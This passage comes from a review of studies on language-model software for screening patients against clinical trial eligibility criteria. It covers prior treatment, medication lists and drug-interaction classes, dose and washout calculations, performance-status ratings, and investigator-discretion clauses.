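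*Large Language Model Augmented Clinical Trial Screening* (Beattie, Owens and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few screening studies to report a prior-treatment criterion separately, though the models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now long out of date. It used the charts of 74 patients at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas and the criteria of a phase 2 trial of radiotherapy in fewer, larger doses for head and neck cancer. Of the 74 patients, 35 had enrolled in the trial, and the researchers picked the other 39 at random from the radiation team's new patients. Clinical research staff set the reference standard by reviewing every chart against 14 criteria. The researchers refined their prompts on 20 of the patients and tested the models on the other 54.

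The trial excluded anyone whose earlier radiotherapy would overlap with the new treatment. Only 3 of the 54 test patients failed this criterion. GPT-4 caught all three with each of the eight prompts, but it also wrongly failed between 3 and 27 of the other 51 patients, depending on the prompt. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 missed all three and correctly passed the other 51. That run was 94.4% accurate, the same as GPT-4's best run, which wrongly failed three patients. These errors would have very different consequences, since a missed case could mean irradiating the same tissue twice.

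GPT-4 was least accurate on two criteria about the patient's earlier cancer history. Its median accuracy across the eight prompts was 74% for earlier radiotherapy and 57% for a rule about another invasive cancer with a disease-free interval of less than three years, compared with 94% for the cancer diagnosis itself. This is some evidence that history is harder to judge than the current state of the disease. However, so few patients failed the two history criteria that the figures mainly reflect wrong rejections and are of very little use for estimating how often GPT-4 would miss a disqualifying treatment. The prompt also mattered as much as the topic, because accuracy on earlier radiotherapy ranged from 50% to 94% depending on the prompt.

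Some of the prompts included tips from a physician. For radiotherapy, the tips were to ignore treatment that had only been planned or consented to, to ignore radiation to other parts of the body, and to assume the patient had received no radiotherapy if the record did not mention any. With these tips, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 54% to 76% in one style of prompt and from 72% to 85% in another. A radiation clinic's charts naturally include radiotherapy that has not happened yet, and the physician refined the tips on the 20 development patients, so GPT-4 had presumably been mistaking planned treatment for past treatment. But the prompts included the tips together, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the tip about planned treatment.

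Beattie and colleagues then examined 42 errors, 21 from each model, across all the criteria.

| Type of error | GPT-3.5 (of 21) | GPT-4 (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| The system did not find the relevant text | 6 (29%) | 1 (5%) |
| The model had the text but drew the wrong conclusion | 15 (71%) | 20 (95%) |

The wrong conclusions often involved the dates of records, the location of tumours or the requirements of the criterion. With so few errors, the difference between the models could be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.09), and the sample is too small to assess prior treatment separately. The first row also includes only text that was in the chart, so treatment at another hospital that the chart did not mention would not show up as an error.

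The system had limited means of working out the order of events. It searched clinic notes from the last six months and gave the model the five passages that best matched each criterion. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise, but Challenges Remain in Improving Inefficient Clinical Trial Screening* (2025), a news report on the journal version of the study, lists the lack of note metadata among the study's limitations, because metadata would have helped the system follow the chronology.

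When a patient had to meet all 14 criteria, GPT-4 again missed most of the enrolled patients, recognising at most 6 of 25. Ranking patients by the share of criteria they met worked much better, with GPT-4's best prompt finding 22 of the 25 and wrongly passing 8 of the 29 others. However, the researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients, which inflates the result.

### Extracting drugs and dates

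Counting lines of therapy and checking a washout period require a dated list of treatments. In *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text*, Yao, Goldner and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can build one from a patient's notes. They used records from 149 people in Pittsburgh with ovarian cancer, breast cancer or melanoma, and the full records of 199 people with colorectal cancer at the Mayo Clinic. Expert annotators created the reference standard. Each entry links a drug to a date and records whether the patient started, stopped or received it on that date.

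The researchers compared a small language model they had trained for the task with three general-purpose open models, LLaMA2, LLaMA3.1 and Mixtral, which they prompted with a few examples. In one version of the test, annotators had already marked the drugs and dates in the notes, and the software only had to link them. In the other, the software had to find the drugs and dates as well as link them. The table gives F1 scores on the test patients. An entry counted as correct if it had the right month.

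| Cancer | Trained model, drugs and dates already marked | Trained model, notes only | Best general-purpose model, notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 95% | 69% | 56% |
| Breast | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| Melanoma | 91% | 40% | 47% |
| Colorectal | 83% | 56% | 38% |

The trained model linked drugs to dates quite well when someone had already marked both. It scored much lower when it worked from the notes alone, partly because errors in finding the drugs and dates carry over into linking them. The researchers used an existing program to find dates, and in an earlier test only 57% of the phrases it marked were correct. The open models were already a generation or more behind when the paper appeared. A current model would probably score higher, but these figures can't show by how much.

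Even a high score on this test would not be enough for checking a washout. The scoring rule required only the right month, but a last dose in "April 2026" leaves the end of a 28-day washout uncertain by about a month. LLaMA2 was particularly weak on end dates. In the colorectal development data, it produced 281 end dates where the annotators had 73. A tool that took the latest date from such a list as the last dose would often be wrong.

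In one note, a passage about 12 cycles of chemotherapy began with "July through December 2055" (the researchers had altered the dates) and then listed the drugs in the last four cycles. The software did not link those drugs to December. The general-purpose models were especially likely to miss such links because they received one sentence at a time, which could separate the dates from the drugs. Yao and colleagues had tried giving LLaMA2 several sentences from a document at once, but its score on the ovarian development data fell by ten points.

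In another record, the software dated a course of chemotherapy correctly, but the patient had received it for leukaemia, not the melanoma under study. A program that counts lines of therapy would have included it, though it probably does not count under the protocol. In a different record, a doctor wrote that the team had "attempted" to treat a man with ipilimumab the week before, but that he had fallen over in the office. The annotators recorded the drug as given, and the software left it out. The sentence alone does not show whether he received any, so the annotators' answer seems at least as doubtful as the software's.

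Annotators also overlooked entries, understandably, since some patients had hundreds of notes. Annotation errors were the second most common cause of the false entries that the researchers sampled, after wrong links between drugs and dates. Routine data entry also produces errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study in radiation oncology, a model's answers matched 83.8% of the routine entries in the test set. A manual review then found that about 7.5% of the routine entries were wrong.

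### Deciding where a line ends

A correct list of drugs and dates still has to be divided into lines of therapy. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, tested this step almost on its own in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. They used data from 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer often treated with many regimens in succession. Trained staff had already turned the records into a dated list of regimens. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, then decided at each of 780 changes of regimen whether a new line had begun. The study compared its decisions with those clinicians had made on the same changes for an earlier research study. Neither the model nor the clinicians were screening patients for a trial.

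| Change of regimen | Number | New line according to clinicians | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to different drugs | 587 | 98.0% | 13 | 2.2% |
| Drug added | 110 | 87.3% | 17 | 15.5% |
| Same drugs repeated | 48 | 27.1% | 13 | 27.1% |
| Drug removed | 35 | 62.9% | 13 | 37.1% |
| All | 780 | 90.5% | 56 | 7.2% |

The model's overall error rate was 7.2%. Calling every change a new line would have produced 74 errors, or 9.5%, only 18 more than the model made. The model did much better than that crude rule on repeated regimens, with 13 errors instead of 35, but slightly worse on switches and additions.

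The errors on repeated regimens probably have more to do with the prompt than with the model's ability to read. The prompt's rule was to continue the current line whenever the main drugs stayed the same, regardless of any gap or the patient's response, but the clinicians counted 13 of the 48 repeats as new lines. A model that always followed the rule would therefore have made 13 errors, as GPT-5-mini did. The counts do not match for every combination of drugs, so at least one error must have another cause. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be between the written rule and the clinicians' practice, and improving the rule would do more to resolve it than improving the model.

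Transplants were difficult because records often don't show the intent of the treatment. High-dose melphalan with a transplant of the patient's own stem cells can complete a planned first course of treatment or treat a relapse. The model got 19 of the 68 changes that involved a transplant wrong. These changes made up 8.7% of the total but 34% of the errors. Oni and colleagues explain that clinicians usually settle such cases from context that isn't in the record. It is therefore hard to call all 19 mistakes by the software. The study doesn't report how often two clinicians would agree on these cases.

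Patients averaged nearly six changes of regimen, so errors added up, and roughly three in ten patients had at least one wrong decision. An error early in the history shifts the number of every later line unless a second error cancels it. The wrong count changes eligibility only for patients near the protocol's limit. If a trial allows up to three lines, a patient who has had seven or eight is ineligible either way.

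GPT-5-mini gave little warning of its errors. It rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of its decisions. Oni and colleagues instead estimated the chance that a decision was wrong from what clinicians had done with similar ones:

estimated error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently they treat that kind of change. The estimate starts close to π and approaches the observed rate as the number of reviews grows. In a simulation, clinicians who reviewed the patients with the least reliable decisions first had to review 45% of patients before the share of the whole group with an uncorrected error fell to 5%. They had to review 62% when the model's own confidence set the order, and 82% when the order was random.

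Yao and colleagues tested the extraction of drugs and dates, and Oni and colleagues tested the counting of lines of therapy from data that people had already cleaned. A screening tool has to do both and then apply the protocol's limit. Its error rate on real notes would probably be higher than 7.2% per decision, but neither study measured it.

### Likely causes without an error rate

Copied text is a plausible source of error that these studies did not measure. Clinicians often paste an earlier history into a new note, so a sentence such as "currently on her third cycle" can stay in the record for months after treatment has ended. Software that gives the sentence the date of the note would place the last dose too late and might judge that the patient has not met the washout requirement. A system that retrieves only five passages, like the one in Dallas, might also retrieve five copies of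 the same paragraph and miss the letter that records the end of treatment.

Automated screening and investigators can also diverge over drug classes. A protocol may exclude patients who have had any drug that blocks the protein PD-1, while the chart says "Keytruda". A current language model should recognise Keytruda as a PD-1 blocker, but it will have more trouble when the record is vague or the protocol does not define the class. One of the timelines in Yao and colleagues' paper has an entry that reads only "chemotherapy", which does not establish whether the patient had a platinum drug. A protocol that limits earlier lines of chemotherapy may not specify whether an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug into the tumour counts. A coordinator can ask the sponsor, but software will usually have to guess unless it can return "unknown".

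Treatment at another hospital may well matter more than either. Yao and colleagues describe patients treated across several health systems and insurers, which makes it extremely difficult to count all their treatments from coded data. If the record omits the adjuvant course of the woman with colon cancer, the software counts two lines and wrongly includes her.

A cancer registry can fill part of the gap. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* used the North Carolina registry as its reference standard. That registry collects the first course of treatment from every facility that treated the patient. A registry like that should show the woman's adjuvant chemotherapy, but the dates of her two later regimens would have to come from the hospitals that gave them or from the woman herself.

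## Criteria on concurrent medication

Software can read a patient's medication list correctly and still misjudge criteria on concurrent medication, because many patients take something different from what is on their list. These criteria look easier to check than criteria on earlier treatment because most hospital records include a list of current drugs.

### Why the list and the patient differ

In *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026) compared three medication lists for 732 Dutch people aged 60 or over with at least five long-term prescriptions. One list came from the family doctor's records, one from the pharmacy's, and one from nurses who visited the patients at home and wrote down what they reported taking, without consulting the practice's list. The lists differed on at least one drug for 72% of patients, and on about 22% of all drugs.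 The data date from 2010 to 2012, but the researchers see little reason to expect substantial improvement since then, because Dutch doctors and pharmacists still lack a common system for prescribing and dispensing.

The versions disagreed on 38% of drugs with variable use, such as those taken only as needed, compared with 16% of those with a fixed dose. The real gap is probably wider, because variable drugs only had to match by name, whereas fixed-dose drugs also had to match on dose and frequency. An entry such as "ibuprofen as needed" could mean three tablets a day or none for months, so it does not show whether a patient breaks a protocol's ban on regular use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. It also gives no date of last dose from which to count a washout.

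Prescription lists also omit most of what people buy for themselves. In the Dutch study, 61% of patients took at least one non-prescription product. Few of these products were dangerous, though nine patients took an oral anti-inflammatory painkiller and one used miconazole, an antifungal that slows a liver enzyme. Aspirin is harder to track because some people buy it and others get it on prescription. *Ascertainment of Aspirin Exposure* (2019) combined medication records with free-text notes to identify who was taking it among nearly 1.9 million American veterans.

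Hospital medication lists omit some drugs that patients take and include some that they do not. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* compared the hospital record with what 64 patients used and found 96 discrepancies. Of these, 58 were drugs missing from the record, such as an inhaler started by a family doctor, and 23 were drugs listed unnecessarily, such as iron tablets still marked as active. *Prevalence of medication discrepancies in patients with cirrhosis*, a pilot study, found that 27 of 50 patients took drugs that were not in their record, and that 16 of those 27 also did not mention drugs that were in it.

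In both hospital studies, drugs missing from the medication list were the more common problem. When a trial prohibits a drug, errors in the list may therefore make false inclusions more likely, even though the software's rule for combining criteria makes false exclusions more likely.

Some discrepancies come from the way record systems exchange data. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* describes a national prescription register that received new prescriptions from doctors' records but sent nothing back. If a doctor changed a dose in the record without issuing a new prescription, the register kept the old dose. In total, 78% of the patients had a discrepancy in their pharmacy list when missing prescriptions were included. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department*, a study in Spain, found that the electronic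 prescription record matched actual medication use for only 35.5% of patients.

*Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, a randomised trial at six American clinics, found that a tool for patients to help correct their medication lists made no difference to the lists' accuracy. Pharmacists took a full medication history from each patient and compared it with the clinic's list. The list had no discrepancies for 8 of 106 patients at clinics with the tool and 9 of 118 at clinics without it.

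These percentages count every mismatch, even minor ones that would affect few protocols, such as a vitamin tablet or a slightly different dose, so they are not error rates for trial screening. The Dutch patients also took eight prescribed drugs on average, more than many trial candidates take. Patients can be wrong about their own drugs, so even the home visits did not establish what they actually took.

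### From a drug name to a prohibited class

The man with pancreatic cancer takes an antifungal, and his trial forbids antifungals that slow the breakdown of the trial drug, because the drug can then build up to toxic levels. Protocols often write this rule as a ban on strong inhibitors of CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks down many medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration calls an inhibitor strong if it raises exposure to a sensitive test drug at least fivefold, and moderate if the increase is between twofold and fivefold.

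To apply the ban, a reviewer has to identify each drug's active ingredients and look up the class of each one. Brand names can hide an ingredient. Paxlovid, a treatment for Covid-19, contains ritonavir, a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. Drugs for the same illness can also differ in class. Among antifungals, itraconazole is a strong inhibitor, fluconazole is a moderate one, and terbinafine has no important effect on CYP3A4. Software that treated all antifungals alike would wrongly reject the man if he took terbinafine. If it searched only for the examples in the protocol, say ketoconazole and clarithromycin, it would wrongly accept him if he took itraconazole.

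Ketoconazole tablets strongly inhibit CYP3A4, but the body absorbs very little ketoconazole from a shampoo, so a screening tool that matches on the ingredient and ignores the route could exclude a shampoo user unnecessarily. A tool can also miss a relevant drug. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases CYP3A4 activity and can make a trial drug less effective, but people in many countries can buy it without a prescription, so it may well be missing from the patient's medication list.

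A language model may have learned many of these classes in training, but a regularly updated drug database is probably safer because a pharmacist can check it and the sponsor can specify which version to use.

### Doses and dates

Many trials of immunotherapy limit steroids, which suppress the immune system. Suppose a protocol allows up to 10 mg of prednisone a day or the equivalent dose of another steroid, and a patient takes 2 mg of dexamethasone a day for swelling around a brain metastasis. Standard conversion tables treat 0.75 mg of dexamethasone as equivalent to 5 mg of prednisone:

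2 mg × (5 / 0.75) ≈ 13.3 mg of prednisone

A patient taking 2 mg of dexamethasone is over a limit equivalent to 10 mg of prednisone, because the highest dose of dexamethasone within that limit is 1.5 mg. A search for "prednisone" would miss the dexamethasone, and software that recognised it as a steroid but compared 2 mg directly with 10 mg would also pass the patient.

Whether a patient is within the dose limit can change from week to week. If the patient's doctor starts at 4 mg and reduces the dose by 1 mg each week, the patient is over the limit for three weeks and under it in the fourth, when the dose is 1 mg. The medication list may contain only the starting dose and a note to reduce it as directed.

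Other protocols accept a drug only if the dose has been stable for a set period, such as 28 days. Software that takes the date of the latest prescription as the start date would reject a patient who renewed the same tablets last week. It would also miss a dose change that a doctor made by telephone and never recorded.

If the patient stops a prohibited drug, the protocol may require a washout of five half-lives. The half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, so after five half-lives about 3% remains (½⁵). For a drug with a half-life of 36 hours:

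5 × 36 hours = 180 hours = 7.5 days

If the patient takes the last dose at 8 a.m. on 1 June, the 7.5-day washout ends at 8 p.m. on 8 June. Software that rounds the washout down to seven days would allow the first trial dose at 8 a.m. on 8 June, 12 hours too early.

The half-life is not in the patient's record, and sources may give several values. For itraconazole it is about a day after a single dose but about a day and a half after repeated doses, so using the single-dose value would shorten a washout of five half-lives from 7.5 days to five. The formula also does not account for effects that outlast the drug. Five half-lives of rifampicin, an antibiotic that increases CYP3A4 activity, take about a day, but enzyme activity takes about two weeks to return to normal. An investigator or trial pharmacist would be expected to know this, whereas software that only does the arithmetic would end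 the washout too early. Washouts after cancer treatment can raise the same problem.

### Aspirin and supplements in the 2018 benchmark

For years, the main public test of eligibility software was a set of records from 288 patients with diabetes at two Boston hospitals. Callies and colleagues also tried their tool on these records. The 2018 National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2), a competition for software that reads medical text, used them for a task on trial eligibility. *Cohort selection for clinical trials* (Stubbs, Filannino and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers took 13 criteria from existing trials. No actual trial used this combination, so Morrison and colleagues class it as a synthetic trial applied to real notes. The two medical experts who labelled the records had no contact with the patients.

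Only two of the 13 criteria are entirely about medicines or supplements. One asks whether the patient uses aspirin to prevent a heart attack, and the other whether the patient has taken a dietary supplement other than vitamin D in the past two months. Neither requires converting doses or checking whether a drug belongs to a prohibited class.

Teams developed their systems on 202 patients and the organisers tested them on the other 86. The winning entry, by Oleynik, Kugic and colleagues, used hand-written rules and had an F1 score of 0.91 across all criteria. *A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials* (Karystianis, Florez-Vargas and colleagues, 2019) describes another rule-based system, which came seventh of 45 submissions, and reports its results for each criterion. The counts below follow from the paper's published rates.

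| Criterion | Patients who met it | Correctly passed | Patients who did not meet it | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin to prevent a heart attack | 68 | 66 | 18 | 9 |
| Dietary supplement in the past two months | 44 | 39 | 42 | 12 |

The system wrongly passed half of the patients who did not meet the aspirin criterion. This had little effect on its overall score because most patients met the criterion.

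The errors on supplements had clearer causes. The system treated any supplement in the latest note as current, and Karystianis and colleagues attribute the 12 patients it wrongly passed to mentions from before the two-month window. It also missed five patients because its dictionary of 136 terms lacked words such as "multivits". The developers had not consulted a clinician, and Stubbs and colleagues found that teams that consulted medical professionals were more likely to have high sensitivity for patients who met the criteria.

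The benchmark also has a rule for missing information that suits medication poorly. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* explains that a patient does not meet most of the criteria, including both of these, unless the record contains evidence that they do. If the record does not mention a supplement, the benchmark's correct answer is that the patient takes none. The studies of medication lists suggest that this answer will often be false, although the experts could not have known that from the records alone.

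### Later results from language models

Language models improved the overall score slightly. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 beat the previous best without worked examples, by two points of micro-F1, which pools all judgements, and six points of macro-F1, which weights criteria equally. Callies and colleagues reported a similar-looking 93% accuracy for o1, but that figure does not come from the 86 test patients alone, because it covers 2,366 judgements, equivalent to 182 patients with 13 criteria each. These overall scores do not show how well the models handled aspirin or supplements.

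Tai and Tannier (2025) report these two criteria separately in *Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges*. They tested seven small open models on their own computers because the terms of use forbid sharing the records.

The best model had an F1 score of 0.73 on supplements, compared with 0.92 for the best system in 2018. Answering yes for every patient would have scored 0.68.

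On the aspirin criterion, Karystianis and colleagues' rules were probably better than the new models, even though the best model scored 0.88 and the 2018 record was 0.77. The 2018 figure appears to be an average of two F1 scores, one for patients who met the criterion and one for those who did not. On the first of these alone, the rules scored 0.92. Answering yes for every patient would have matched the best model's 0.88, because 68 of the 86 patients met the criterion.

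The instructions for the aspirin question may have contributed. Tai and Tannier gave the models worked examples, and one of the sets they published contains doubtful reasoning. In one example, 325 mg of aspirin counts as a low dose on the grounds that a low dose is less than 325 mg. In another, four baby aspirins from an ambulance crew count, though they were presumably emergency treatment for chest pain and not prevention. In a third, a patient whose note lists aspirin without a dose does not qualify, though a chart reviewer might well accept that for someone with heart disease. A model that followed these examples could still disagree with the experts.

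These models are old, and a current one would probably do better on both criteria. Ghosh and colleagues noted in November 2024 that the data were unavailable, so it may not be possible to test this on the benchmark.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 with separate results for medication criteria seem to be scarce. The closest is an evaluation by Callies and colleagues at 30 American sites, where staff had seen the software's answers before giving their own. It reports 86% accuracy for treatment criteria, a category that includes surgery, a ban on earlier use of biological drugs and a requirement for a stable dose of steroids. Because this figure is an average, the software could be much better at recognising current drugs than at checking whether a dose has been stable, or the reverse. Anonymisation in the study also removed or altered dates, which could have affected any criterion with a time limit.

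The worked examples show how software could misidentify strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, convert steroid doses incorrectly or miscalculate a washout from a half-life, but none of these results gives an error rate for these tasks.

### Drugs that can be stopped or replaced

Software and investigators can disagree even when the medication list is complete and accurate, because an investigator can find out whether a patient still needs an excluded drug. Suppose the man with pancreatic cancer takes itraconazole for an infection. Software correctly reports that he takes a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor and does not qualify on the day of the search. The investigator agrees, but calls the doctor treating the infection to ask whether the patient still needs the drug.

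The prescribing doctor might already plan to stop itraconazole next week, or might be willing to switch the patient to isavuconazole, a moderate inhibitor, if the protocol bans only strong ones. If the patient takes his last dose of itraconazole on the morning of 1 June and the protocol requires five half-lives, he could start the trial drug on 9 June. But if itraconazole is the only drug that controls his infection, stopping it could harm him more than missing the trial would. The investigator has to weigh these risks with the patient and the prescribing doctor, and the medication list contains almost nothing that would help. A drug that has finally controlled someone's epilepsy, for example, is usually much harder to replace than an antacid.

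Patients should give consent before they stop a drug solely to enter a trial, so a prohibited drug that could be replaced will usually still be on the medication list at prescreening. Software that applies the criterion strictly will reject these patients, even though the investigator would want to consider them.

If a protocol excludes any patient who "currently takes a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor", software can try to check this from the record because the criterion covers only present use. "Requires treatment with a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor" also depends on whether the patient could manage without the drug, so it resembles criteria based on the investigator's opinion. A model that treats the two phrases as equivalent will exclude some patients whom the second one allows.

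The reference standard determines whether such a rejection counts as an error. Chart reviewers who apply the criterion to the record as it stands would also reject the man on itraconazole. But if the study compared the software with actual enrolment, and he joined the trial after switching drugs, the rejection would count as a false exclusion. Fang and colleagues' label "ineligible for now" seems to suit him better than a plain rejection. A coordinator, though, would find the drug's name, its class and the length of the washout more useful than any label, because those are the facts to discuss with the prescribing doctor.

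## Criteria that need clinical judgement or missing information

Deciding whether the man with pancreatic cancer can manage without itraconazole takes clinical judgement. Protocols require similar judgements about a patient's fitness, the severity of other illnesses and the likelihood that the patient will follow the schedule. Two clinicians with the same complete record may reasonably differ on these. Other criteria have a clear answer, but it is missing from the record because nobody has yet asked the patient or done the test. A better model could come closer to an experienced clinician's judgement, but someone would still have to collect the missing information.

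| Criterion | Why the record may not settle it | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Performance status of 0 or 1 | Clinicians rate the same patient differently | The investigator's assessment |
| No severe heart disease | The protocol may not define "severe" | A definition from the sponsor, or the investigator's judgement |
| Life expectancy of at least three months | It is a forecast | The investigator's estimate |
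| Agreement to use contraception | Nobody has asked the patient | A conversation |
| Adequate kidney function in the past 14 days | Nobody has done the test | A blood test |

### Performance status

Performance status is a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. Many cancer trials use the ECOG scale, which runs from 0 (normal activity) to 4 (unable to get out of bed). Patients at 1 have symptoms but are up nearly all day, those at 2 spend less than half the day in bed, and those at 3 spend more than half. Software can copy the score from a clinician's note or, if none is recorded, infer it from remarks such as "walks to the shops". Either way, the score depends on somebody's impression of the patient at a particular visit.

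Those impressions vary between clinicians. For *Performance status assessment in cancer patients* (1993), Sørensen, Klee and colleagues had three oncologists in Copenhagen interview the same 100 inpatients, usually within three hours and without looking at the hospital records. All three gave the same score to only 40 patients, and the kappa was 0.44. They agreed much better on whether a patient scored 0 to 2 or 3 to 4, a common cut-off for trials at the time. When one oncologist chose 0 to 2, another did so 92% of the time, and for 3 to 4 the figure was 82%, which works out to a kappa of about 0.7. But many cancer trials now accept only 0 or 1, and the study does not report agreement at that cut-off. A score of 2, just beyond it, had the lowest kappa of any score, at 0.31.

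Clinicians can disagree even when they rate patients from the same few written sentences, a task closer to what software does. Datta, Ghosal and colleagues (2019), in *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?*, gave 12 written cases to 72 doctors and nurses at a cancer hospital in Kolkata, with the scale in front of them. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.17. Depending on the case, 19% to 57% of them gave the score that three oncologists had agreed on. They tended to give worse scores to women and better scores to patients with socially desirable traits, such as a man who looked after his grandchildren.

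These results probably exaggerate the usual disagreement, because the cases concentrated on scores from 1 to 3, where rating is hardest, and the raters had an average of only 4.4 years in oncology. Datta and colleagues also cite a study of 209 patients in which agreement between two oncologists reached 0.91. Agreement tends to be higher when patients are fitter overall, according to *Moving beyond Karnofsky and ECOG Performance Status Assessments with New Technologies*. *Performance status score* (Blagden, Charman and colleagues, 2003) compared the scores that 98 people with lung cancer gave themselves with their oncologists' scores, and found a weighted kappa of 0.45, where near misses receive partial credit. All of these ratings were unaided, and a software suggestion might shift them.

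In interviews for the Kolkata study, one trainee reported scoring any patient between 1 and 2 as a 2, to be safe. A consultant complained that junior doctors give a 1 to patients who have few symptoms but use a wheelchair. If a trial accepts only 0 or 1, software that reads both notes perfectly will reject the borderline patient and accept the one in the wheelchair. An investigator who met the two patients might well decide the opposite in both cases. A better language model would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from the scores in the notes.

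### A heart failure trial where software beat the staff

The RECTIFIER study is a good test of the view that people always do better than automated screening on criteria that need judgement, although the model it used, GPT-4, is now dated. Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, ran the system on 1,894 patients whom staff had already screened for COPILOT-HF, a trial of remote care for heart failure. The system used clinical notes from the past two years, an average of 120 per patient, to answer 13 questions that database queries could not settle reliably.

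One expert clinician set the reference standard in a blinded chart review. The study compared the software with trained study staff who had no clinical licence. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility*, the hospital group Mass General Brigham's own account, calls them research coordinators. These staff prescreen patients, so the comparison did not include the investigator's decision to enrol a patient.

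| Criterion | Patients who met it | Staff accuracy | RECTIFIER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic heart failure | 1,374 of 1,654 | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Active chemotherapy | 72 of 1,469 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Severe aortic valve disease | 25 of 1,482 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Overall eligibility | 1,162 of 1,509 | 89.1% | 92.7% |

Symptomatic heart failure was the only one of the 13 criteria with a clear difference between the staff and the software. The staff made about 137 errors on it and the software about 35. The criterion requires judgement because breathlessness and swollen legs have many causes, and the reviewer has to decide whether heart failure is causing them.

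Unlu and colleagues describe an older woman with obesity who had symptoms, raised pressures in her heart and a left ventricle that did not relax properly. Her doctor had written that she "does not have heart failure" solely because her NT-proBNP, a blood marker, was normal, and the study staff followed the note. RECTIFIER answered that she did have heart failure, and the researchers agree with its answer because the marker's thresholds are not well established in people with obesity. They could not tell how GPT-4, the model RECTIFIER uses, reached that answer. GPT-4 received only the three passages that best matched each question, which may not have included the doctor's sentence.

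If the woman's own doctor had set the reference standard, the staff would have been right and the software wrong. The study used a single expert, so we can't know how often a second would have disagreed. The researchers had also tuned the system on 382 other patients, partly against an expert clinician's answers, which may have fitted it to one person's reading of the criterion. Still, a gap of six percentage points across more than 1,600 patients is good evidence that software can beat trained staff at a judgement based on a chart. A cardiologist who can examine the woman and repeat her tests has much more information than either the software or the staff.

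The high accuracy on the valve criterion, which concerns the severity of another illness, means little because only 25 patients had severe disease. Answering "no" for everybody would have scored 98.3%. The software made about nine errors and the staff about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This criterion is also relatively easy for one about severity, because a heart scan report usually grades the valve. A protocol that excludes "clinically significant heart disease" without defining it requires much more judgement from the reader.

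Accuracy also depends on whether the software receives the questions separately or together. RECTIFIER handled each criterion separately, at about 10 cents per patient. Putting the exclusion questions into one prompt cut the cost to 2 cents, but sensitivity for overall eligibility fell from 92.3% to 73.7% and specificity from 93.9% to 77.9%.

### "In the investigator's opinion"

Many protocols explicitly leave part of the decision to the investigator. *Exploring Barriers to Inclusivity*, an analysis of European cancer protocols, quotes a clause that excludes patients with any disorder that "in the Investigator's opinion might jeopardize the participant's safety or compliance with the protocol". The trade publication Clinical Trials Arena quotes an even broader clause, which allows exclusion for "any other reason the Investigator deems exclusionary".

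*Excluding People With Disabilities From Clinical Research* (2022) found that 85% of 97 protocols gave investigators broad discretion over eligibility. According to PharmaNewsIntel's *How Excluding Disabled Populations from Clinical Trials Impacts Care*, the share was 100% for diabetes, 93% for dementia, 76% for lung cancer and 67% for depression. *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability?* found that only 9.2% of trials allowed exclusion at the discretion of research staff. But it used registry entries, which are often shorter than the protocol and may leave out a catch-all clause, so the 85% figure is probably a better guide to what a coordinator has to apply.

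Software can help with an opinion clause by listing facts the investigator may want to consider, such as missed appointments or an earlier withdrawal from a trial. If it labels the patient "not excluded", it is predicting an opinion the investigator may not have formed yet. A panel of chart reviewers also has to predict that opinion, so agreement between the panel and the software would show little about what the investigator will decide. Under the combination rule with "unknown" as a third answer, no patient fully qualifies for a trial with such a clause until the investigator has given an opinion.

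Sponsors could replace some of these clauses with criteria that software can check. For example, "unlikely to comply" might become "missed three or more appointments in the past six months". The argument for this is partly about fairness, since one expert told Clinical Trials Arena that no clear guidelines define what investigators' discretion covers. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* classes exclusions based on a physician's opinion as only "potentially justified". Nagarajan and Muniyandi (2026) found ambiguous criteria and exclusionary language in over a third of the protocols they examined, and warn that these may keep out people with disabilities. But no list of rules can anticipate every danger, and a fixed limit on missed appointments would exclude a patient who missed three because the hospital cancelled her transport. A discretion clause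 limited to safety, with a written reason for each use, seems a reasonable compromise.

### What the Nancy researchers left out

PANCR-AI, the French pancreatic cancer study, avoided many of these problems by removing criteria that the tumour board reports did not cover. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* lists life expectancy, contraception, consent and biological samples among the removed criteria. Life expectancy differs from the others because it would need a clinician's estimate even if the record were complete.

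In 6 of the 12 trials, the researchers analysed fewer than half of the inclusion criteria, and those six trials supplied 189 of the 341 patient-trial pairs. In TEDOPaM, the trial with the most candidate patients, they analysed 4 inclusion criteria (31%). The published percentages imply that, across all 12 trials, they analysed about 46% of inclusion criteria and about 79% of exclusion criteria.

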